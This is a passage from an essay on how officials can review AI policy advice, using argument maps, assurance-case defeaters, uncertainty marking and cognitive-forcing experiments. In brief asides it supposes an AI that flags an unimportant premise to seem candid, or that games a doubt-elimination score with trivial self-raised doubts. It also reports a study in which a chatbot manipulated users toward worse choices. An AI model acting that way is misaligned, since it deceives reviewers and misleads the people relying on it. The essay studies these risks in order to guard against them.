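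Recent work on safety cases suggests different ways to help reviewers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* argues that substantive improvement doesn't require new notations or tools. Hobbs and colleagues add more information to the diagram and suggest that a language model could search it for warning signs such as hasty approvals. This search could spare reviewers tedious work, but it would cover only what the authors had recorded. The carmaker's engineers would have had no reason to record the advertisements.

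### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

After the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, official reviews partly blamed errors in intelligence analysts' judgment, and a 2004 law made structured techniques compulsory in American intelligence work. Richards Heuer developed one of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates in each cell how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

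She then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how this can produce an odd ranking. Suppose hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly fit A and hardly anything supports B. ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias by concentrating on evidence against each hypothesis, but its scoring ignores the evidence in favor.

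Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of about 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to use ACH, which these analysts had just been trained in, and let the rest work however they liked. The analysts read about a detained man from one of four tribes and estimated the probability that he belonged to each. They knew how common each tribe was, and how common twelve features, such as being employed or speaking a certain language, were within each tribe. The table compares the correct answer with the one an analyst would reach by weighing all twelve features perfectly but ignoring how common the tribes are. Both are calculated from the figures the analysts received, treating the features as independent within each tribe.

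| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability from the features alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who ignored the population shares would rank the Acanda first, although they are the least likely of the four. ACH has no step that requires analysts to consider such shares.

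Analysts who used ACH were better at judging which features were useful, but those who worked without it gave probabilities that were slightly more accurate and followed the rules of probability slightly better. Neither group did well, and both showed the unpacking effect that support theory predicts. Statistical adjustments helped much more than the matrix. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61 percent.

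The experiment was small, and its puzzle included exact numbers, which real intelligence seldom does. ACH might do better with vague reports and many documents. The American government's handbook describes it as highly effective when there is a lot of data, but cites no evidence. An earlier study by Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who weren't analysts but had no effect on analysts.

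Chang and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that structured techniques counter a bias in one direction without any check for the opposite bias, and that they neglect random inconsistency in judgment. Mandel and colleagues cite a study in which intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident. A technique that taught those analysts to doubt themselves more would have made their forecasts worse.

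The usual defense of structured methods is that they make analysis more transparent. The American handbook describes the main function of ACH as bringing the analyst's hypotheses and evidence into the open, and a colleague who can see the ratings can challenge them. This could be valuable even if the method doesn't improve the analyst's own accuracy. The experiment didn't test this benefit, because the analysts worked alone and didn't have to review each other's matrices. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers the same flawed analysis as a matrix or as prose and counting how many find the flaw.

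The result would probably depend on where the flaw was. A reviewer can question a wrong rating because it appears in a cell. But the standard matrix has no row or column for the population shares, so the reviewer could check all 48 cells of the tribal puzzle and still accept the wrong tribe.

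## Finding and marking the weakest link

A reviewer rarely has time to check a whole argument. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say that people who evaluate an assurance case should understand the overall argument and take a few "deep dives" into parts of it, rather than redo the developers' work. Marking the weakest link of an argument map could show an official which part to examine closely, and might also make the map look less finished. But "weakest link" can mean at least four things, which can apply to different boxes on the same map.

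### Four meanings of "weakest link"

The weakest link could be the premise least likely to be true. On the licensing map, that is the claim that firms will stay, which has a probability of 0.55.

It could also be the premise to which the conclusion is most sensitive. Suppose the co-premises are independent, so that P, the chance that they all hold, is the product of their probabilities. If the probability of premise i rises slightly and the others stay the same, P rises by that amount times the product of the others:

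Sensitivity to premise i = ∂P/∂pᵢ = P / pᵢ

With P at 0.376, the sensitivity is 0.376/0.55 = 0.68 for firms staying and 0.376/0.95 = 0.40 for measuring compute. Since P is the same for every premise, the least probable premise always has the highest sensitivity, and the first two meanings agree. The ratio P/pᵢ is also what P would become if premise i were certain, so even if the official knew that firms would stay, the whole case would have only a 0.68 chance of holding.

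A third candidate is the premise that people have checked least, which can't be identified from its probability. The AI may have given 0.90 to the claim that dangerous capabilities track compute after comparing dozens of models, or because many people repeat it. A premise with evidence attached to its box may still be poorly supported. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure it describes subtracts that likelihood from the likelihood if the claim is true, then divides by the sum of the two. Suppose the firms have pledged to stay, and would make this pledge with a probability of 0.90 if they meant to stay and 0.80 if they meant to leave. The score is then 0.10/1.70, or about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the pledge is very weak evidence that they mean to stay.

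Finally, the weakest link could be the premise most worth checking, given how long the check takes. Suppose the official accepts the advice if it is more likely right than wrong. On the earlier figures (0.90 if all the premises hold, 0.30 if any fails), the chance that it is right is 0.53, so she accepts. If a check shows that a premise is false, that chance drops to 0.30. She then rejects the advice, which raises her chance of deciding correctly from 0.30 to 0.70. The expected gain from settling premise i is therefore 0.40 × (1 − pᵢ). The number of days each check takes is invented.

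| Premise | Probability | Sensitivity | Expected gain | Days needed | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities track compute | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.002 |
| The ministry can measure compute | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.004 |
| A license holds back release | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.040 |
| Firms will stay | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 30 | 0.006 |

Based on these figures, she should start by reading the draft law to check the premise about licenses, although that premise is neither the least probable nor the most important. The table even overstates the value of researching firms, since no study could settle what they will do.

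### How a second reason changes the ranking

Now suppose the AI adds an independent reason to the map: a treaty that the country has signed already obliges it to license large training runs. This would justify licensing by itself, and the probability that it is true, q, is 0.95. The chance that at least one of the two reasons holds is:

1 − (1 − P)(1 − q) = 1 − 0.624 × 0.05 = 0.97

The sensitivity to each of the original premises is now (1 − q) × P/pᵢ, a twentieth of what it was. For the premise that firms stay, it falls from 0.68 to 0.03. The four premises keep their order, but the order hardly matters any more, because the advice would have a 0.95 chance of support even if every firm left. The sensitivity to the treaty claim is 1 − P, or 0.62. The treaty claim therefore matters most, even though it has one of the two highest probabilities on the map, and a program that marked the lowest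 probability would point the official to the wrong box.

In an engineering example from Hobbs and colleagues, two pieces of evidence suggest that an algorithm is correct. The engineers are 90 percent confident in their record of the test results, but tests alone give the claim only 17 percent support. They are 50 percent confident in a formal proof that nobody has reviewed, which would settle the matter if correct. If nothing else supports the claim, confidence in it is 1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17)(1 − 0.50), or 0.58. Ten more points of confidence in the proof would add 8.5 points to the total. The same increase for the test record would add less than one, even though the 17 percent support from tests is the lowest number in the example.

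People need to know how the premises combine before they rank them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidence up through the whole argument as a general method. The result was always very low and took little account of the argument's shape. Claims under one conclusion may cover different circumstances or support it in different ways, and these cases need different formulas.

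A crux is a premise whose truth or falsity would change the reviewer's decision, so it depends on the reviewer as well as on the argument. Without the treaty, all four premises are cruxes for an official who accepts advice at any probability above 0.50, since she would change her mind if any of them proved false. Another official thinks that a mistaken license would do 1.5 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, so she needs a probability of at least 0.60 and refuses at 0.53. Certainty that firms would stay would raise the probability to 0.71 and change her decision, but certainty about any other single premise would leave it at 0.58 or lower, so that premise is her only crux. An AI can calculate sensitivities from the map, but it can't identify a crux unless it knows how sure the reviewer needs to be.

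### Who can find the weak point

The easiest way to find the weakest premise is to have the advising AI give each one a numerical rating of doubt as it draws the map. But a model that is wrong about a premise may well misjudge how doubtful it is. A model trained to persuade might also flag a premise that matters little to its conclusion in order to seem candid.

Statistical checks don't rely on the model's stated opinion. One kind involves asking the model the same question many times and looking for claims that vary between answers. This can miss the errors an official most needs marked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual claims, warns that such checks show the least uncertainty when a model confidently repeats the same false claim every time.

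Another kind of check uses the probability that the model assigned to each word or symbol as it wrote. A low probability may only mean that there were many good ways to continue. A programmer can call a new variable almost anything, so any one name is improbable without being a mistake. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct faulty code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. When the code had no marks, the programmers kept 79.3 percent of its words and symbols. They kept 76.8 percent of those to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities, so a low probability hardly predicted what people would change.

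The researchers also built an "edit model" from the corrections that six other programmers had made to each piece of code. Only 53.5 percent of the words and symbols it picked out survived. Past corrections were a much better guide than the model's own probabilities, but a new policy argument has none. Codex is also several generations old, and a symbol in a program is very different from a premise. No published experiment seems to have tested how often a current model can pick out the weakest premise of its own policy advice.

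A second model could look for weaknesses instead. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension in which a language model highlights fallacies in online comments, with an average accuracy of 84 percent. If a second model wrongly flagged 16 percent of sound inferences, it would raise about three false alarms on a map with 20 of them. It may also miss the same weaknesses as the first model, particularly if both learned from the same texts. And readers may defer to it. The paper cites a study in which people adopted an AI's credibility labels even when their own judgment had been right.

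The reviewer knows things about her ministry that no model does, but she is short of time and may already favor the conclusion. She can also easily miss a weakness that several boxes share. Suppose the first two licensing premises, the most probable of the four, both come from one consultant's report, and the map has no box for the consultant's reliability. If doubts about the consultant lower each premise to 0.70, P falls from 0.38 to 0.22. A ten-point drop in the chance of firms staying lowers P only to 0.31, so the consultant's reliability is the weakest link in this case.

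Software can search for this kind of brittleness, as Hobbs and colleagues' program did with one reviewer's approvals. The researchers use the ratio of confidence in the main claim before and after such a change, rather than the exact figures, because the starting values are only estimates. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a cruder version for unfinished arguments, in which engineers enter exaggerated values, such as 95 percent for high confidence and 5 percent for low, and see which changes have the largest effect.

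### Ways to show doubt on a map

Color is the simplest way to show doubt, but it depends on a threshold. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes a search tool that colored a number green if the model gave it a probability above 50 percent and red otherwise. By that rule, all four boxes on the licensing map would be green, although their joint probability is 0.376. Coloring the shared arrow by the joint probability would show the doubt, because the arrow would be red.

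A defeater records where a doubt applies and the reason for it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe software in which anyone who doubts a box or an inference can attach a defeater to it, shown as a red node. Until someone resolves the doubt, the software treats the target and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, but not as false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If the doubt proves justified, the developers must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the risk. If it proves unjustified, they can keep the defeater and its refutation on file for anyone who later has the same doubt.

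Here is how a defeater might work on the licensing map:

1. The official suspects that the draft law sets a time limit on tests. She attaches a defeater to the third premise: "Firms may release a model if its tests take more than 90 days." The premise becomes unsupported, and so does the advice.
2. She reads the law and finds the limit. The testing office tells her that a full set of tests takes about 120 days.
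3. A colleague attaches a defeater to her defeater, arguing that the ministry can extend the limit. She finds that it can do so only if the firm agrees, so his objection fails and hers stands.
4. If the law stays as it is, she lowers the third premise from 0.80 to 0.40. The joint probability falls to 0.19 and the chance that the advice is right to 0.41, so she rejects it. If the ministry removes the limit, she might raise the premise to 0.90, which would bring the chance that the advice is right to 0.55.

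Working through the defeater showed her what the ministry would have to change, while a colored box would have shown her only that the premise was doubtful.

Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case from doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. BlackBerry QNX used this approach in its 2018 safety case.

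Scoring such an argument by the share of doubts removed can mislead. A team that has removed four doubts out of four scores higher than one that has removed eight out of ten, though the second team may have searched much harder. An AI could also get a perfect score by raising a dozen trivial doubts about its own advice and removing them all. *Assurance 2.0* ties confidence to both the number and severity of the doubts that engineers have dealt with, which is more sensible but harder to calculate.

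The same paper proposes countercases, in which a separate team argues for the opposite conclusion. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. But if it works entirely on its own, it may raise objections unrelated to the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated the idea when they proposed it.

Safety engineers disagree about whether evaluators should see the doubts, called defeaters. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide or show the defeaters. The case for showing them is stronger with AI advice, because an official who sees only the finished map can't tell which objections the AI considered.

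### Experiments on marking uncertain output

Marks worked best in an experiment in which 120 people used the search tool described above to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool was reliable for the first two pairs of cars, but it often gave a wrong measurement for the third. On that pair, 26 percent of people chose correctly without marks, 53 percent when the tool marked doubtful numbers in red, and 58 percent when it also marked the others in green. People who saw marks asked the tool again more often before they decided.

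The researchers designed this task so that the marks would be useful. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so its errors usually came with low confidence and a second query usually produced the right answer. An official who sees a red mark on the forecast about firms cannot get the answer by making a second query.

In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, each programmer corrected three pieces of code: one without marks, one with marks based on Codex's probabilities, and one with marks from the edit model. The marks based on Codex's probabilities brought no benefit. With the edit model's marks, programmers finished in 8.6 minutes, compared with 9.6 with Codex's, and changed more of the marked code. Their programs passed 50 percent of the tests, compared with 38 percent without marks and 30 percent with Codex's, but these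 differences were not statistically significant. The edit model was a best case, because the researchers had built it from corrections to the same code.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared highlights with a general warning. Its 400 participants answered law-school logic questions and estimated quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the model's least probable words highlighted, while others saw an ordinary answer followed by a reminder to verify the information. Of the three changes tested, only the reminder significantly improved how well people distinguished good advice from bad on the logic questions. The highlights may have failed because the reasoning in a logical argument doesn't necessarily go wrong at an improbable word.

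Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, came closest to testing an argument map with uncertainty marked on it. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, and a third saw improbable words shaded red. The fourth saw a map of supporting and opposing statements, each with the AI's estimate of its uncertainty. Everyone could follow links or search the web. The d' and c in the table come from the paper's estimated acceptance rates.

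| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 | 4.25 |
| Single score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 | 4.09 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 | 4.16 |
| Map with uncertainties | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 | 3.96 |

People who saw the map accepted almost exactly as many right answers, and as many wrong ones, as people who were shown no uncertainty. They were also less confident in their own answers, so the map did not produce illusory rigor. The shaded words came closer to producing it, because they raised acceptance overall but not accuracy.

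However, people with the map checked less on their own. They clicked links on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. The paper gives different click rates elsewhere, so the size of the drop in clicks is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display as a substitute for outside checking. People saw the map and the uncertainties together, so either could have had this effect.

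The map may have helped people aim their web searches. Those who had it searched on 34 percent of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16 percent of those it got right, while the group shown no uncertainty had no significant difference between the two. The map still didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because the questions were too hard to settle with a quick search.

### What readers infer from unmarked boxes

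A mark on one box can change how people read the others. In misinformation research, the implied truth effect is when people find an unlabeled false claim more believable because other claims carry warnings. *SpanUQ* raises the same worry about AI answers, since a reader who sees a few highlighted passages may reasonably assume someone has checked the rest.

Several of the programmers said they assumed unmarked code was correct, but their edits give little sign that the marks made them neglect it. With the edit model's marks, they kept 87.1 percent of the unmarked words and symbols, compared with 79.3 percent of all words and symbols when there were no marks. Some gap is expected, because the edit model had already marked the parts that most needed changing. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that programmers kept about 87 percent of the same unmarked parts even when nothing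 was marked.

How much harm the effect could do depends on how often the marks land on the real fault. Let b be the share of false premises that a reviewer catches on a map without marks. On a map with marks, she catches a share m of the false premises that carry a mark and a share u of those that don't. If a is the chance that a false premise carries a mark, then marking helps her catch more of them when:

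a × m + (1 − a) × u > b, or a > (b − u) / (m − u)

Suppose a reader catches half of the false premises when the map has no marks. When some premises are marked, she catches 90 percent of the marked false ones and 30 percent of the unmarked false ones. Marking then helps only if more than a third of the false premises are marked. A system that relies on consistency checks to decide what to mark might fall below that share whenever the AI is confidently wrong.

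A map could reduce the risk by marking which boxes someone has checked. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe assumes that a step is sound unless it has a defeater. This is reasonable for developers who are supposed to examine every step, but it would be a poor default for an official who receives a finished map from an AI. It would be better to lower confidence in any claim that nobody has challenged, as *Assurance 2.0* suggests.

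Missing considerations are harder to deal with because the map has no box for them that could be marked. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example in which a teenager asks his father whether a friend may drive him to a game. The case for the friend is that he meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. The father could check all four claims and still not consider how often young men in general have accidents.

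One of the programming tasks had a similar gap. Codex's code didn't handle a special case, and the highlights couldn't show this because they could only mark existing code. Three of the nine programmers who saw the edit model's highlights fixed the highlighted error but missed the special case. Two of the eleven who saw no highlights also fixed that error and missed the special case. These numbers are too small to show whether the highlights made a difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting notes in the margin where something may be missing.

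The claim that nothing else counts against the advice is hard to judge, but putting it in a box gives a reviewer somewhere to attach a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of a newly installed light. The bulb, switch and wiring all work, but the defeater attached to the claim of completeness is that any of them might soon fail. *Assurance 2.0* proposes a placeholder claim, "something missing here", which stays unsupported as a reminder that the argument has a gap. On the licensing map, the official could attach the staffing problem to a box like this, but she would have to think of it first. If every map came with the same placeholder, she would probably learn to ignore it.

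## Making reviewers think before they accept

A reviewer can ignore a mark on a map or a placeholder for what may be missing. Cognitive forcing instead adds a step that makes her think before she can accept the advice. She might have to give her own answer first, or name an assumption behind one of the AI's reasons.

### From the clinic to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often misdiagnose because they put the facts together badly, not because they lack knowledge. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) distinguishes two remedies. Training teaches doctors about common biases in the hope that they will avoid them later. Forcing functions interrupt the decision itself, for example with a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis becomes final, or a rule that the doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative.

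Results in medicine are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses in case scenarios, and a study by Sherbino in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors. These findings are compatible, because a student can fail to use a strategy she learned earlier but has the checklist in front of her when she makes a diagnosis.

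Buçinca and her coauthors applied forcing functions to AI advice because they doubted that people evaluate each explanation. They suspected that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves this impression.

They tested this with 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals. The task was to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In two plain designs, the advice and an explanation appeared at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs forced some thought:

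- People had to click a button to see the advice.
- People answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people using the plain designs followed it in 64 percent of answers, compared with 48 percent for the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 8 to 27 percent. People who worked without AI got 49 percent of the same questions right, so the bad advice still lowered accuracy considerably even with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

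Forcing did not improve performance overall. People found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they probably did a little worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts acceptance of right advice at 67 percent with forcing and 72 percent without.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were not significant. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong, so a ministry that chose its software by asking officials what they liked could easily choose badly.

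Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, the taste for effortful thinking that seemed to matter in the argument-map experiment on puzzles. Overreliance fell from 77 to 57 percent among these people and from 50 to 37 percent among the rest, though the second drop was not significant. However, the researchers tested each half of the sample separately, which doesn't show that the gains differed. On questions the AI got wrong, correct choices of ingredient rose by 21 points in the high-need half and 17 points in the other. The gap was clearer for the complete decision, which included the replacement. Correct decisions rose by 9 points in the high-need half and 3 points in the other.

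### Asking what a plan assumes

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the forcing experiment whose materials most resemble argument maps. They used plans, which list the steps an AI proposes to take. Like a map, a plan divides the AI's thinking into short statements that a reviewer can examine one at a time, although the statements describe actions instead of giving premises.

The 214 participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, such as analyzing customer reviews of an app, along with the draft that the AI had written from each plan. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the fault. There were four groups:

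- The assumptions group (45 people) chose a step and said what the AI had assumed, either by picking from a list or in their own words.
- The what-if group (50 people) chose the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group (59 people) answered both prompts.
- A fourth group (60 people) just clicked a button to proceed.

The table shows which differences were statistically significant. Both V and r measure the strength of an effect, from 0 for none to 1 for the strongest possible.

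| Measure | Significant differences between groups | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lower with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.19 |
| Underreliance | None | – |
| Accuracy of feedback | Higher with assumptions than with what-if | V = 0.12 |
| Changing the readiness rating | More often with assumptions than with what-if or no prompt | V = 0.12 for each |
| Overall mental load | None | – |
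| Mental demand of the prompt | Lower with assumptions than with both prompts | r = 0.12 |
| Helpfulness of the prompt | Higher with both prompts than with assumptions or what-if alone | r = 0.17 and 0.10 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance, but the difference was significant only against the what-if group, which had the highest. The effect size for that difference was V = 0.19, which is a gap of about 19 percentage points if about half of the faulty work got through. The difference between the assumptions group and the group with no prompt was not significant, and that comparison matters more to a ministry deciding whether to add a prompt. The what-if prompt may have made people slightly worse at catching faults.

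The paper also says that people found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but that difference was not significant either. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each prompt, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the what-if prompt.

An appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks reverses the main result, giving the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, at 33 percent, compared with 52 percent for no prompt. The most likely explanation is that the analysis swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, because it also shows people being more accurate on the faulty plans, whereas the main results show they were less accurate on those. If so, the adjusted figures would be 67 percent with the assumptions prompt and 48 percent without, which is more favorable to the prompt than the main analysis. But the appendix gives two very different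 significance levels for this comparison, so it can't settle the question.

The interviews show how the prompt could work. One interviewee skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When the prompt sent them back to a particular step, they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information nobody had given it. In an argument map, that assumption would be a missing co-premise.

Another person said the assumptions "gave insight into how the AI thinks". That is doubtful, because GPT-4o wrote the assumptions in response to a separate request, and there is no evidence that they influenced the plan. So a prompt meant to reduce overreliance might also give people a false sense of understanding the AI.

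### An AI that questions the reviewer's reasons

Software can make people examine their own reasoning instead of the AI's. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) tried this in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* with 402 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Some worked alone. The rest gave their own answer first and then got one of three kinds of help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. One group saw the AI's recommendation with reasons, and another saw evidence for and against each price band.

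In the last group, people selected the features of the house that supported their answer, and the AI looked for weaknesses in that selection. If someone ignored the kitchen, for example, it might ask how much adding kitchen quality would change their confidence. It showed its own estimate, along with figures from past sales, only after they replied. It never showed which price band it would have chosen.

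The table compares these results with those of the food experiment. The d' and c values are calculated from the acceptance rates and are approximate, since people chose among several answers instead of saying yes or no.

| Task and kind of help | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food: plain explanation | about 72% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Food: forcing | about 67% | 48% | 0.49 | −0.19 |
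| Houses: recommendation | 79.8% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.64 |
| Houses: questions about own reasons | 71.9% | 54.3% | 0.47 | −0.34 |

In the food experiment, forcing seems to have made people both more cautious and better at telling right advice from wrong. In the house experiment, almost all of the change was increased caution. Overreliance fell from 67 to 54 percent, but underreliance rose from 20 to 28 percent, and people were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone. The two other kinds of AI help did improve accuracy.

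Also, the people in the last row never saw the AI's answer, but the researchers counted them as accepting it if they ended up with the same price band. Some of the drop in overreliance may therefore come from the missing recommendation rather than the questions.

The questioning reduced overreliance only among people who knew something about property markets, had a university degree, or called themselves very familiar with AI. An official who knows her field may therefore benefit more than the average participant. But Tian and colleagues compared many subgroups, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

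### Judging before seeing the AI's view

The simplest way to force reviewers to think is to have them answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made better decisions when they did this. But people get attached to their first answer. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong.

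One proposed remedy is to keep the human and AI judgments separate. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides independently. In a simulation using existing data from ten sets of decisions, including medical diagnoses and judgments of fake news, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

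The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, because people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A second person who hadn't seen the advice rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 percent of the time, while people who had already given the right answer kept it 80 percent of the time when the AI contradicted them.

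Separate judgments look promising for a ministry that wants the most correct decisions from a reliable AI, but they are a poor choice if the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors. They also make an argument map useless, because no decision-maker would read it. That removes any illusory rigor, but the ministry also loses whatever it could have learned from the AI's reasons.

### Forcing steps for an argument map

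Of these ideas, an initial judgment is the easiest to add to a map. The software could hide the advice and the map until the official has written down the probability that the ministry should license large training runs, along with her main worry. Suppose she writes 0.45 and worries about finding staff. When the map opens, she will probably notice that no box mentions staff. If she had seen the map first, she might have considered only what its four boxes covered.

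The reviewer can also use her first estimate to check how much the map influenced her. By the earlier figures, the AI's own probabilities imply only a 0.53 chance that the advice is right. If she moves from 0.45 to 0.75 after reading the map and can't name anything she learned that justifies the increase, the map's appearance may have persuaded her.

Blank boxes would address omissions. The software could draw an empty fifth box under the bracket, labeled "What else has to be true?", and another beside the advice, labeled "What cost or alternative is missing?" The official would have to fill in both before accepting. If she writes the staffing premise in the first, with a probability of 0.70, the chance that the advice is right drops from 0.53 to 0.46, so she no longer accepts it. In the second, she might write that the ministry could just require firms to report large runs.

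This may work, because managers who had to come up with more causes for a fault tree accounted better for the ones it left out. But an official who can't think of anything to add might conclude that nothing is missing. In a similar approach, the AI withholds part of its explanation so that people must work it out, but it is unclear how well this works. Ghosh and colleagues say that such partial explanations reduced overreliance, while *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, says they reduced it less than full explanations did.

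To stop doubt from getting lost along a chain, the software could open the map one level at a time and make the official rate each link before she moves on. Take the version of the licensing map with intermediate conclusions:

1. She sees only the premises about compute and tests, and the conclusion that no dangerous model from a licensed firm comes out untested. The software asks what the link between them assumes. She answers that the tests must be able to reveal the dangers.
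2. She rates the conclusion at 0.68, the same as the AI's figures imply.
3. The next level opens, with the premise that firms will stay. Her 0.68 remains visible beside the conclusion below it.
4. The software asks how likely it is that both statements are true. With the AI's 0.55 for firms staying, and treating the two as independent, she gets 0.37.

Seeing the 0.68 reminds her that the intermediate conclusion isn't settled. The first step uses the assumptions prompt, which has the best results of the prompts for plans. Rating every link on a large map would be tedious, so the software could request ratings only for links that someone has marked as weak.

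The most direct response to a one-sided map would be to require an objection. The official couldn't accept the advice until she had written the best argument against it, for example that firms could train their models in a neighboring country and still sell them at home. The software could then ask, in the style of Tian and colleagues, how her confidence would change if half of the firms did this, and only afterward show the AI's estimate. Unlike a two-sided explanation, in which the AI writes the objections, this requires her to find one herself.

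None of the founding experiment's three designs required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues say the experiment did, and others sometimes describe it as a test of this idea. Better support comes from the students who predicted jury votes after hearing one side. Rating the other side's likely arguments made their predictions much less biased.

*AI Watchdog* is less encouraging about written answers. In its experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance by steering them to a worse hotel. Without protection, they followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7 percent. When the same warning also required a written reply, people complied about as often as those with no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the reply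 may have had an effect too small to detect. The paper suggests that writing a reply took attention away from the message itself, or that some people used the reply to justify what they already wanted to do. An official might likewise justify her preference by writing an objection she can easily dismiss.

| Forcing step | Failure it addresses | Closest evidence | Tests on argument maps |
|---|---|---|---|
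| Initial judgment | The map's look or choice of topics shapes the verdict | Buçinca and colleagues | Everyone answered first in the puzzle experiment, so it can't show the effect of doing so |
| Blank node | Missing co-premises and considerations | Fault trees | Students filled in blank boxes, but only to test their memory |
| Rated link | Doubt gets lost along a chain, and inferences lack a co-premise | Ghosh and colleagues | None, only a proposal |
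| Required objection | The map gives only one side | Predictions of jury votes | None, only a proposal |

### What forcing costs

The most serious cost is good advice that reviewers reject. In the house experiment, questioning people's reasons lowered acceptance of right advice by 7.9 percentage points and of wrong advice by 12.7 points. Let p be the share of advice that is right, and r the number of times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. On these figures, the questioning does more good than harm if:

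r > (7.9 × p) / (12.7 × (1 − p))

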